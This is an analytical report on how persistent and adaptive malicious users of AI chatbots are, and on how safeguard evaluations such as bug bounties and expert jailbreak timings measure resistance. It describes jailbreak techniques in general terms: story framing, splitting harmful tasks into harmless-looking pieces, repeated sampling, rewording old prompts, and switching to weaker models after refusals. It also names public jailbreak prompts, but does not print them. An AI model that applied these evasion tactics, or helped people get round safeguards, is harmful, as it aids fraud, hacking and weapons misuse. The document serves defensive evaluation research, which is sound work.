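# Persistence and Adaptivity of Real Malicious Users of AI Systems

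## What are persistence and adaptivity, and why do they matter for AI safeguards?

Persistence and adaptivity describe how people who misuse AI systems respond to safeguards, which include every measure against misuse, from a model's trained refusals to identity checks at sign-up. Persistence is how much effort a person spends before getting the forbidden help, giving up or being banned. Adaptivity is how much they change their method, account or model in response to a safeguard.

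Persistence and adaptivity matter because testers increasingly measure safeguards by the time it takes to defeat them. A company or government institute has a skilled person try to get past a model's safeguards and records how many hours it takes. Whether seven hours is a lot depends on how persistent and adaptive the model's malicious users are after release. Much of what outsiders know about these users comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse that they found on their own services and shut down.

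### What a provider does with a forbidden request

If someone asks a chatbot for a program that steals saved passwords from other people's computers, the first safeguard is the model itself, which developers train to decline such requests. But a refusal ends only that request, and the person can make another. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations.

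Besides the model itself, another safeguard is the classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs several classifiers at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of harm, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). If a classifier detects a likely attempt to write malware, the system can give Claude extra instructions that steer it toward a harmless answer. In a narrow set of cases, the system can stop the answer altogether.

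Refusals and blocks deal with single exchanges, but some misuse only shows up across many of them. Each message from a network of fake political commentators, for instance, may look innocent. Anthropic therefore also summarizes interactions and checks the summaries for misuse at the account level. Staff investigate patterns of violations and then warn the user or, in severe cases, terminate the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That total is not a count of malicious users, because it includes bans for breaching the terms of service and the rules on supported countries.

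The layers work at very different speeds. A refusal takes seconds, but a ban may come only after weeks of use, and a patient user can do a lot in that time.

### Basic terms

A malicious user is a person or group that knowingly uses an AI system to cause harm or for a purpose its provider forbids. This includes someone who has a chatbot write e-mails impersonating a bank, but not a gardener whose question about rat poison sets off a classifier. The definition also covers people who may not intend harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service, by routing their traffic through the United States. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, but the platform's operator meets the definition because it knew about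 the block and built a way around it.

An attempt is one try at getting forbidden help, but sources count attempts in different units, so a figure such as "forty attempts" is hard to interpret unless the unit is stated. A person who asks for the fake bank e-mail, is refused, and asks again in different words has made two attempts if each message counts, but one if each conversation counts. Other sources count accounts or hours of work.

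A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. An ordinary jailbreak may work for one question and fail for the next, but a universal jailbreak works on most forbidden requests in a domain. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, records universal jailbreaks for every system the institute had tested. The answers its testers extracted this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Once one persistent person has developed a universal jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work, until the provider blocks it.

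Persistence and adaptivity don't always occur together. Someone who sends the same refused request every evening for two weeks is persistent but hardly adaptive. Someone who turns to a rival company's chatbot after one refusal and gets the answer there has adapted with little persistence. Users who are both persistent and adaptive are more troublesome. In one case from Anthropic, an AI lab sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests, each using a different technique to draw out reasoning that Anthropic keeps hidden. The vast majority failed, but the lab then built a larger campaign on the few that had worked.

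### How the effort ends

A malicious user's effort can end in success, in giving up, in a ban, or in a move to another model.

A malicious user may not need persistence to succeed. Anthropic found a China-based studio using Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. The studio's instructions read like an ordinary role-play set-up, and neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in any single exchange. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, so the studio had almost no obstacles to overcome. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Anthropic banned the accounts after the harm had occurred.

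Giving up is the hardest outcome to observe, because someone who quits after two refusals and never returns leaves a company little to investigate. The case Anthropic does describe is that of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that wanted to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model at the time. Zhipu eventually dropped the effort because Fable's safeguards kept degrading it. Its employees then turned to a less guarded Claude model and to another American lab's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

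A person whose account is banned may open another. After Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the virologists' platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise describes the return of an influence operation (a covert propaganda campaign) that probably came from Russia. It seems better to treat a ban as final only if the person stays away, which a provider can rarely confirm.

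Users who switch models to avoid safeguards sometimes stay with the same provider. A researcher planning experiments on the adaptation of bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher used only Anthropic's weakest class of models, because classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mainly clerical help. The developer of the virologists' platform wrote software that automatically sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and does not always stay with one AI model.

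A single company can't easily tell whether a user has quit or gone elsewhere, because the forbidden requests stop in both cases. The difference matters a lot to everyone else, since a person who has moved to a weaker model still gets some help.

### Seven hours of expert work

The AI Security Institute tested the protections against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert red teamer, a tester who plays the attacker, needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. Getting past the later system's protections took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar jailbreak.

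That is a real gain of roughly fortyfold, but it was measured by testing the safeguard against an expert. The number of real users who get through depends on how many of them would work that long, which the test did not measure.

The same seven-hour safeguard can leave different levels of risk in two populations, even though its test result is the same. In the first, everyone gives up after about five minutes. Practically nobody gets through, and a safeguard half as strong would have worked just as well. In the second, almost everyone also gives up after five minutes, but a few people continue for weeks. Those few have a good chance of getting through, and doubling the safeguard's strength might delay them by only another day. If they also have the most serious plans, the difference in risk is larger than a count of successes would suggest.

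This picture is too simple in treating the safeguard as if it always fails after seven hours. Some people will get lucky and succeed sooner, and a beginner makes less progress in an hour than an expert does. Adaptivity also changes the time needed, because someone who comes across a jailbreak that another person has already found skips most of the seven hours. The institute's own tester did more or less this in the 10-minute case.

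The seven hours also come from biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains. In other domains, the AI Security Institute often found jailbreaks much more easily. Basic, widely available ones worked on some recent systems, and models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. A fraudster and a would-be poisoner using the same chatbot may therefore face quite different obstacles. Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off the other protections. A user who gets an answer still has to act on it to do harm, and the institute cautions that its measure does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

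### Who is on the other side

Curious users want to see whether they can get an AI system to do something its provider forbids. They fall under the definition because they know it is forbidden, but many don't plan to use the answer. They may well be the largest group. Threat reports are a poor place to look for them because companies choose notable cases, and Anthropic says its own cases "aren't typical misuse".

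A petty criminal works alone or with a friend or two and wants money soon. Such a person probably has little patience with refusals, since an old scam template or another chatbot will often do. But working alone no longer means doing little damage. Anthropic describes a single French-speaking hacktivist, a hacker with political motives, who attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks in a month-long campaign that ran entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that give software access to a model. In a study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that orchestration, roughly the ability to make AI systems and tools work together on an attack, separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones, and that technical skill no longer does.

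In an organised fraud group, persistence comes from the organisation rather than from individual temperament. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based network that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. Its members used ChatGPT to write to victims, draft staff announcements, and keep records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines. Some conversations referred to detention and escape. A person working off a debt in a guarded compound cannot choose to give up when the chatbot keeps refusing. The group continues as long as its business makes money, and it can switch to another type of scam if one stops working.

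State-linked groups have budgets and long-term goals, and AI is usually one of several tools they use. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports on a Russian campaign that set up a fake research centre and recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Banning the campaign's ChatGPT accounts removes a writing aid but does not close the centre. Some of these groups have also automated their repeated attempts to get past defences. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild the malware until they could not. The group was evading security software, but the same method could also be used against AI safeguards.

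Some companies misuse a model in order to copy it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. Google (2026) reported in February 2026 that private companies around the world frequently attempted this. At that time it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models from advanced persistent threat groups, the well-resourced hacking teams that often work for states. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one pool and quickly shifted its traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, redirected its campaign within 24 hours of the release of a new Claude model, according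 to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, although it was responding to an opportunity rather than a safeguard.

No single average would describe all these users. If one counts messages, a few companies far outweigh everyone else, and the mean is far above any curious user's effort and far below Alibaba's. The median would probably reflect people who leave after a few minutes and hide the few who stay for weeks. Users' aims differ as much as their effort, so how long a company keeps trying to get training data is weak evidence about how long someone who wants a pathogen would keep trying.

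Even the number of users behind an account can be uncertain. One account that Anthropic investigated, which had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days, was a reseller relay, a service that passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls. More than a dozen unrelated customers were behind it, so the message volume didn't show that any one user was extraordinarily persistent. One of them had used Claude to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox.

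## How do evaluations measure how long a safeguard holds?

A time-to-failure evaluation measures how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard. Its designers choose a set of forbidden tasks, decide what counts as a failure, recruit testers, and record how many hours or attempts each tester uses. They must also decide how to count testers who stop without succeeding. Each of these choices can change the result a lot.

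Anthropic's first bug bounty for its constitutional classifiers, whose results appeared in January 2025, is a good example. A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding flaws. Developers train constitutional classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

### Choosing the tasks and defining failure

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The goal was a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten. A single answer would matter less, because an untrained person needs help with many steps of making a weapon and often can't tell when the model is wrong. A single answer would also matter less in hacking, because serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, according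 to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model). Someone who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would make slow progress.

Language models graded the answers against a list of points a good answer would contain. A jailbreak counted as universal if all ten answers had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, and nobody found one. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gives, nobody got more than six of the ten answers. But participants extracted some harmful information, so a test that counted any harmful answer as a failure would have recorded several failures.

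One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifier, which had worked correctly. That is reasonable for judging a classifier but not for judging a deployed product, since a real user would have the answers whichever component failed.

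People also disagree about whether a safeguard has failed after release. SecurityWeek reported that someone claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after Anthropic launched it in 2026, and that Anthropic disputed the claim. Fable 5 passes requests in sensitive areas to a less capable model, so anyone who gets an answer to such a request has to check which model wrote it.

A jailbreak can succeed and still produce poor answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested two attacks that get past classifiers by breaking up the request and disguising the answer. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of very hard science questions without the attacks, but only 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. A test that only checks whether the model refuses would not measure this loss or the difference between the two attacks.

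### Counting the hours, including those that lead nowhere

Anthropic invited 405 people to the bounty through the company HackerOne and offered up to $15,000, depending on how many questions a participant got answered. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent a mean of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs, which they calibrated against participants' own reports.

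Even an exact total would not show how persistent each participant was. It averages less than 12 hours per invited person, but 40 people working full-time for three weeks would produce the same total. Those 40 would probably test the safeguard harder, because by their third week they would have learned from the first two, while 400 people with a day and a half each would mostly try the same obvious attacks.

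Nobody found a universal jailbreak during the bounty, so it measured only how long the safeguard held without failing. Statisticians call such data censored, because observation ended before the event happened. Censoring also matters when some testers succeed. Suppose four people attack a safeguard. Two succeed, after 5 and 9 hours, and the other two give up after 20 hours each. A standard method divides the total hours by the number of successes, which gives 54/2 = 27 hours per success. Averaging only the two successful times gives 7 hours, which is too low because it ignores 40 hours of failed work. Treating the other two testers as if they had succeeded at 20 hours gives an average of 13.5 hours, which is still too low because they would have needed longer than that.

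The method assumes a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per hour that the safeguard fails, given that it has held so far. It also assumes testers are interchangeable. Both assumptions are doubtful, since some testers learn as they go and others run out of ideas.

When a test produces no successes, dividing the total hours by three gives a rough lower limit on the average time per success. If the true average were shorter than that, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a success. For the bounty, the lower limit is about 1,600 hours per universal jailbreak, but it applies only to people like those who took part.

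### What later classifiers and bounties showed

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later ran similar bounties on several versions of the classifiers, now with eight questions. Because the versions received different amounts of testing, they mainly compared the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

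The oldest version used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Its successor, the exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the request, which makes a disguised answer easier to recognise. A third version saves money by screening every exchange with a cheap classifier and passing the suspicious ones to a better classifier.

| Version | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
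|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |

The people who found the jailbreaks reported the hours in the last column themselves. The rise from 27 to 100 hours is weak evidence because the second figure comes from a single jailbreak. Both figures also leave out the time spent by everyone who found nothing.

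The fall in the vulnerability rate is better supported, although the exchange classifier's result alone is weak evidence for it. If that classifier were no better than the old pair, we would expect about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five. On the same assumption, a result as good as the two-stage version's would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. But Anthropic had also changed the questions and the rewards by then, which may explain part of the fall.

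The zero in the last row depends heavily on who was testing. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues then built a final version that also monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. Testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours. The divide-by-three rule gives a lower limit of about 570 hours per success, again for testers like these.

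### Expert hours at the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute uses its own specialists instead of a crowd. In its best-known result, from December 2025, it measured how long an expert took to find a universal attack that made a model comply with most of the biological requests its developer had trained it to refuse. The time rose from 10 minutes in one test to over seven hours in the other. The two attacks worked about equally well, so the tests differ mainly in the effort required.

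The institute reports only one time for each system, so readers cannot tell how much times vary between experts. The 10 minutes also exclude the work of discovering the publicly known weakness that the expert used. Part of the 40-fold rise therefore reflects the difference between looking up an attack and inventing one. That difference could disappear as soon as someone published a jailbreak for the second system.

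The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the rise as an improvement "between model generations". That may be too generous, because the institute does not name the two systems and they may come from different companies. Jailbreak times differ a lot between companies even at the same moment. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies gives about 30 minutes for one provider's latest model and about five hours for another's. The type of request matters even more. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones, a 30-fold difference that is nearly as large as the rise over six months.

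These gaps seem to reflect how much work a company puts into its defences. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". One reason is that seven hours of work by the institute's own team may produce a stronger attack in 2026 than in 2025. Davies reports that the team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders improved.

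The institute's published results for 2026 models mostly concern hacking. In April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. For Claude Fable 5, the institute needed hours to jailbreak single exchanges and days to extend the attack to longer tasks.

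The institute tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, and OpenAI repaired the safeguards after each one. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expects that more testing would find similar ones.

The six hours for GPT-5.5 were spent on hacking requests, while the earlier seven were spent on biology, where defences were already strongest, so the two figures don't show that progress has stopped. The six hours may even be an improvement, since 10 minutes had been enough for some requests outside biology, but the models and the testers' access differ too much to be sure.

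### Counting attempts instead of hours

Many tests count attempts rather than hours because software can send thousands of requests in the time a person takes to type a few dozen.

The simplest of these tests sends the same request repeatedly. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model, 100 times. They used no jailbreak and kept the randomness at the default setting of a popular program for running such models. None of the requests had succeeded when they sent each one only once.

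With 100 answers per request, the success rate depended on the judge. A keyword check, which counts any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success, gave 100%. A classifier gave 80%, and a larger language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were gave 50%. One of the researchers also read through the answers informally, and about 42% of the requests seemed to have at least one real success. These judgments were subjective but agreed well with the language model's grades. Some of the other apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

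Repeated attempts amplify the effect of a careless judge, because each new answer is another chance for an error. A judge that wrongly counts one harmless answer in a hundred as a success would report at least one false success about 63% of the time over 100 independent answers to the same request. A high success rate after many attempts may therefore reflect the judge's errors more than the safeguard's weakness. Even so, a rise from none of the requests to around half is large, and it required no skill. This result doesn't carry over directly to current commercial models, which are much better trained and have classifiers around them.

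The number of attempts allowed can also change which jailbreak looks best. On another small model, Nguyen and colleagues compared a method that keeps rewording the request with one that wraps it in a story. Rewording scored 64% and the story method 32%. When the researchers limited each method to five answers per request and cut rewording from five parallel searches to one, the story method scored 66% and rewording 16%.

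Real users rarely repeat themselves word for word, so developers also run multi-turn tests, in which the attacker reads each answer and adjusts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots the results against the number of attempts allowed. If ten attempts are allowed, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The plot is more informative than a single success rate because readers can look up the result for whatever number of attempts seems realistic. The test covers only the model's own refusals, not the classifiers that protect the released product.

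Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test that uses a language model as the attacker. The attacker gets 400 calls, learns when a safeguard has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Each task has a concrete goal, such as locking a victim's files and sending the key to the attacker, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. The 400-call limit is another form of censoring, since the test cannot show whether a failed attack would have succeeded with more calls.

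Outside testers also worked on Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. By the divide-by-three rule, this rules out only an average below about 25 hours per success, so it is much weaker evidence than it seems from the number of requests. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked for information on 200 harmful or borderline topics and got useful answers on two, both borderline.

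Automated tests can cover far more requests than human testers can. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Automated tests can also search at length for one type of attack. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 chip-hours (about 80 years on a single chip) searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best jailbreak it found barely reduced the model's skill. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it solved none. Chip-hours can't be compared with an expert's hours, though both are sometimes reported as "hours of red-teaming".

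### How testers differ from real malicious users

Most tests probably make a safeguard look weaker than it will be against some kinds of real user and stronger than it will be against others.

Many expert tests underestimate how long a safeguard would hold against real attackers because the testers know so much about it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the institute the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that checks for forbidden content, and live information on how the classifiers labelled each message. A real attacker gets none of this and often has to guess which safeguard caused a refusal. The private companies that test OpenAI's models have also worked on several launches in a row and reuse their earlier techniques, and few criminals have comparable skill or practice.

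Testers can also fail as often as they like. In Cunningham and colleagues' test of the oldest classifiers, participants sent about 53,000 queries for every high-risk vulnerability they found. A real user who sent even a small fraction of that would risk a ban. OpenAI expects frequent refusals and bans to slow down anyone who needs repeated help with a biological weapon. A test that leaves out bans therefore exaggerates the danger, but less so the more easily a banned person can come back.

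Developers usually fix the jailbreaks that testers report, so the released product is somewhat stronger than the tested one. The test therefore underestimates how long the released safeguard will hold, but only slightly if similar jailbreaks are easy to find.

Other differences make tests overestimate how long a safeguard will hold. Private testing of GPT-5.6 involved four organisations and lasted a little over a month. After release, anyone with an account can attack the model for as long as it is on sale, and if one of them finds a universal jailbreak and publishes it, others can use it too.

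Bounty participants can be more or less persistent than real users attempting jailbreaks, depending on what each stands to gain. A prize of up to $15,000 is more than most curious users would ever gain from a jailbreak, so participants probably try harder than those users would. But a participant who has made no progress after several evenings has a good reason to stop, whereas a state's hackers draw a salary whether or not they succeed, and a fraud group may expect to earn far more than the prize.

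Some tests also set attackers a harder task than real users face. A fraudster who wants one convincing fake letter from a bank does not need a universal jailbreak, but a test that counts only universal jailbreaks would record a success for the safeguard even if the fraudster got the letter. The first constitutional classifiers were also a prototype that refused many more requests than later versions did. A company could hardly sell a product that strict, so the 4,720 hours of testing were spent on a stronger safeguard than customers would encounter.

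Real users can also combine several models, and a test of one model alone may miss this. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. In ten of them, the testers had split a hacking task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, which hid the overall aim from Fable 5.1. Four of these ten sessions ended with a working attack on a known weakness, but only because a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic did not treat these sessions as serious failures, partly because it expects that weaker models could produce comparable results on their own. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, but the system card reports no test of the weaker models alone, so it is hard to know how much Fable 5.1 contributed.

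## How many attempts do real malicious users make?

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many attempts a typical malicious user makes. Anthropic and Google describe what particular groups did, and academics have studied jailbreak forums and public chat logs, but none of this work counts the attempts of each malicious user. It suggests, roughly, that most people stop after a few tries and a small minority carries on for weeks or months. The evidence is much weaker on how large that minority is and how dangerous its members are.

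### What the companies' records leave out

To count attempts properly, a company would need to know which of its users are malicious, which accounts belong to the same person, and which requests belong to the same effort. It would also have to include the people it never caught.

Threat reports can't show how many attempts malicious users typically make, because they cover only notable cases. All but one of the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against hacking. The report therefore provides little evidence of how long people keep trying against the models that testers find hardest to jailbreak.

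Providers are also more likely to detect persistent people. Suppose every forbidden message has a 1% chance of alerting the provider. If 1,000 people send three messages each and ten people send 300 each, the provider would notice about 30 of the first group and nine or ten of the second. The heavy users make up about 1% of this population but about a quarter of the people caught. Real detection is less regular than this, but someone who sends more messages generally gives the provider more chances to notice. Anyone who knows only about the people caught will probably overestimate how persistent malicious users are.

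Counting attempts per account can also understate persistence, because one user who spreads the work over many accounts looks like many users who each tried briefly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a China-linked hacking group that used relay software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Each company could see only its own part of the group's requests. A reseller's relay can cause the opposite error, because its many customers can look like one very persistent user.

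Ban totals don't solve the problem either, because a person banned three times counts three times. Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. That total is useful mainly for showing how few of the banned accounts anyone has described publicly.

### What 832 banned accounts can tell us

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse over one year. It includes only accounts whose activity Anthropic had recorded in enough detail to classify. Even if all 832 bans had fallen in the second half of 2025, they would make up only about one in 1,700 of Anthropic's bans in those six months. Someone who asked for malware and left after two refusals would hardly have produced enough detail, so the sample probably leans towards more active users.

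The researchers summarized what each account's user had done, then matched the actions in each summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. They found 13,873 actions across 482 techniques, and the median account had used Claude for 16 techniques.

The study does not count attempts per person, and nobody could work out that number from what it reports. Its 13,873 actions, which are not attempts, average 16.7 per account. That is almost the same as the median number of different techniques, so the researchers seem to have recorded each technique about once per account, however often the user asked for it. A person who requested help with hiding malware 200 times may have the same entry as a person who requested it once. The figures also don't separate requests that Claude refused from requests that it fulfilled.

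It does show how broad and risky the activity was. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depended on the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 on how much the model could help, and up to 30 on the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, while the median number of techniques stayed at 16. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The rest would mean that users were asking for more dangerous kinds of help, which doesn't show that they were trying harder to get it.

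The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27), explaining only about 7% of the variation. The correlation for technical skill was similar (0.28) after the researchers removed skill itself from the score. The account with the maximum score of 100 had used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It belonged to a group that had broken into government networks in several countries, with Claude doing much of the work.

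The type of request was more informative. Only 54 of the 832 accounts had used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network, but those accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Most users wanted help with earlier stages of an attack, such as writing or disguising malware.

The study gives no support to the idea that the busiest accounts are the most dangerous, and Guru and colleagues note that the highest-risk users often looked ordinary in the type and volume of their techniques. It doesn't rule out a link between persistence and danger, because breadth is only a loose stand-in for persistence. This matters for the use of time-to-failure results. If the most persistent users were also the most dangerous, a developer could treat the number of blocked requests as a warning sign and worry less about everyone else.

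Counting messages would not have shown how many attempts users made either. About 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs on the user's computer. One instruction to such a tool can start dozens of actions, so a short conversation may contain more hacking than a long one.

### People who write and share jailbreaks

Unlike most threat reports, jailbreak forums show what the same account did over many months. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year. The prompts came from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites, and two existing collections.

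The researchers traced jailbreaks to 803 user accounts. Of these, 632 (79%) shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 kept improving and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most prolific account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

The 28 persistent accounts were 3.5% of the total, but they posted about 250 prompts, nearly a fifth of the collection. If every account had the same 79% chance of stopping after each prompt, practically none of the 803 would have reached nine prompts. Either a few people were far more committed from the start, or people became more committed as they went on.

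If commitment grows with success and attention, a safeguard that makes early attempts fail may prevent some people from becoming persistent. If the persistent few were committed from the start, early failures will mostly drive away people who were about to leave anyway.

Shen and colleagues found some evidence that people persist when a jailbreak works. They sorted the prompts into 131 families of similar wording. Over 90% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and these small families lasted 42 days on average and involved two accounts. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts. They suggest that a jailbreak that works encourages people to spread it and write variants, while those that don't work soon disappear. But a family that lasts longer also has more time to collect accounts, so the figures can't show whether the spread or the longevity came first.

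Posted prompts are also a poor measure of attempts on a model. One post may follow 200 private failures, or the poster may have copied it from another site. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, but the researchers found only 183 accounts that had shared jailbreaks there. The other members may have tried the prompts they read about, or may only have been curious.

The data probably leaves out some of the more careful users. The Discord users behind one family of jailbreaks asked others not to share the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Those prompts took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. A group that kept its prompts more secret would be missing from the data.

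Persistence also took little effort in 2023. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November of that year, about 71% of the tested jailbreaks worked less than a tenth of the time. But changing 10% of the words in the most effective jailbreaks raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. Someone who only needed to reword an old prompt could stay active for months. The 28 accounts might not have lasted as long against the classifiers that protect today's best-defended models, and it is hard to know how many of the people behind them would have worked harder instead.

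### Repeated attempts in public chat logs

Chat logs contain the attempts themselves. WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, offered free access to ChatGPT models between April 2023 and May 2024 to people who agreed to let the researchers publish their conversations. It contains about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses.

In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) looked for seven well-known jailbreaks, which many users had copied word for word from the internet. They counted a use as a success if an automatic filter flagged the chatbot's answer as toxic. The averages in this table are their totals divided by the number of addresses.

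| Jailbreak | Uses | Addresses | Uses per address | Success rate | Successes per address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% | 11.4 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% | 6.6 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% | 4.4 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% | 4.3 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% | 3.9 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% | 1.9 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% | 0.7 |

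Narotica was used 18.5 times per address, and most of those uses succeeded. People seem to have returned to it because it worked, rather than persisting after failures. The two jailbreaks with the lowest success rates also had the fewest uses per address.

Do Anything Now usually failed. Its 2,337 uses from 531 addresses produced about 370 successes, so at least 160 addresses never got a flagged answer with it. At a success rate of 16%, one success would take about six tries on average, but the average address made 4.4. Many people apparently gave up on this jailbreak fairly soon, although some may have switched to a better one.

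These averages could come from very different distributions. All 211 addresses may have used Narotica about 18 times each, or 200 of them may have used it three times each and the other 11 about 300 times each. Zhao and colleagues did not publish the breakdown, but the released data include scrambled addresses that would let a researcher estimate it. An address only approximates a person, though, since addresses change and several people can share one.

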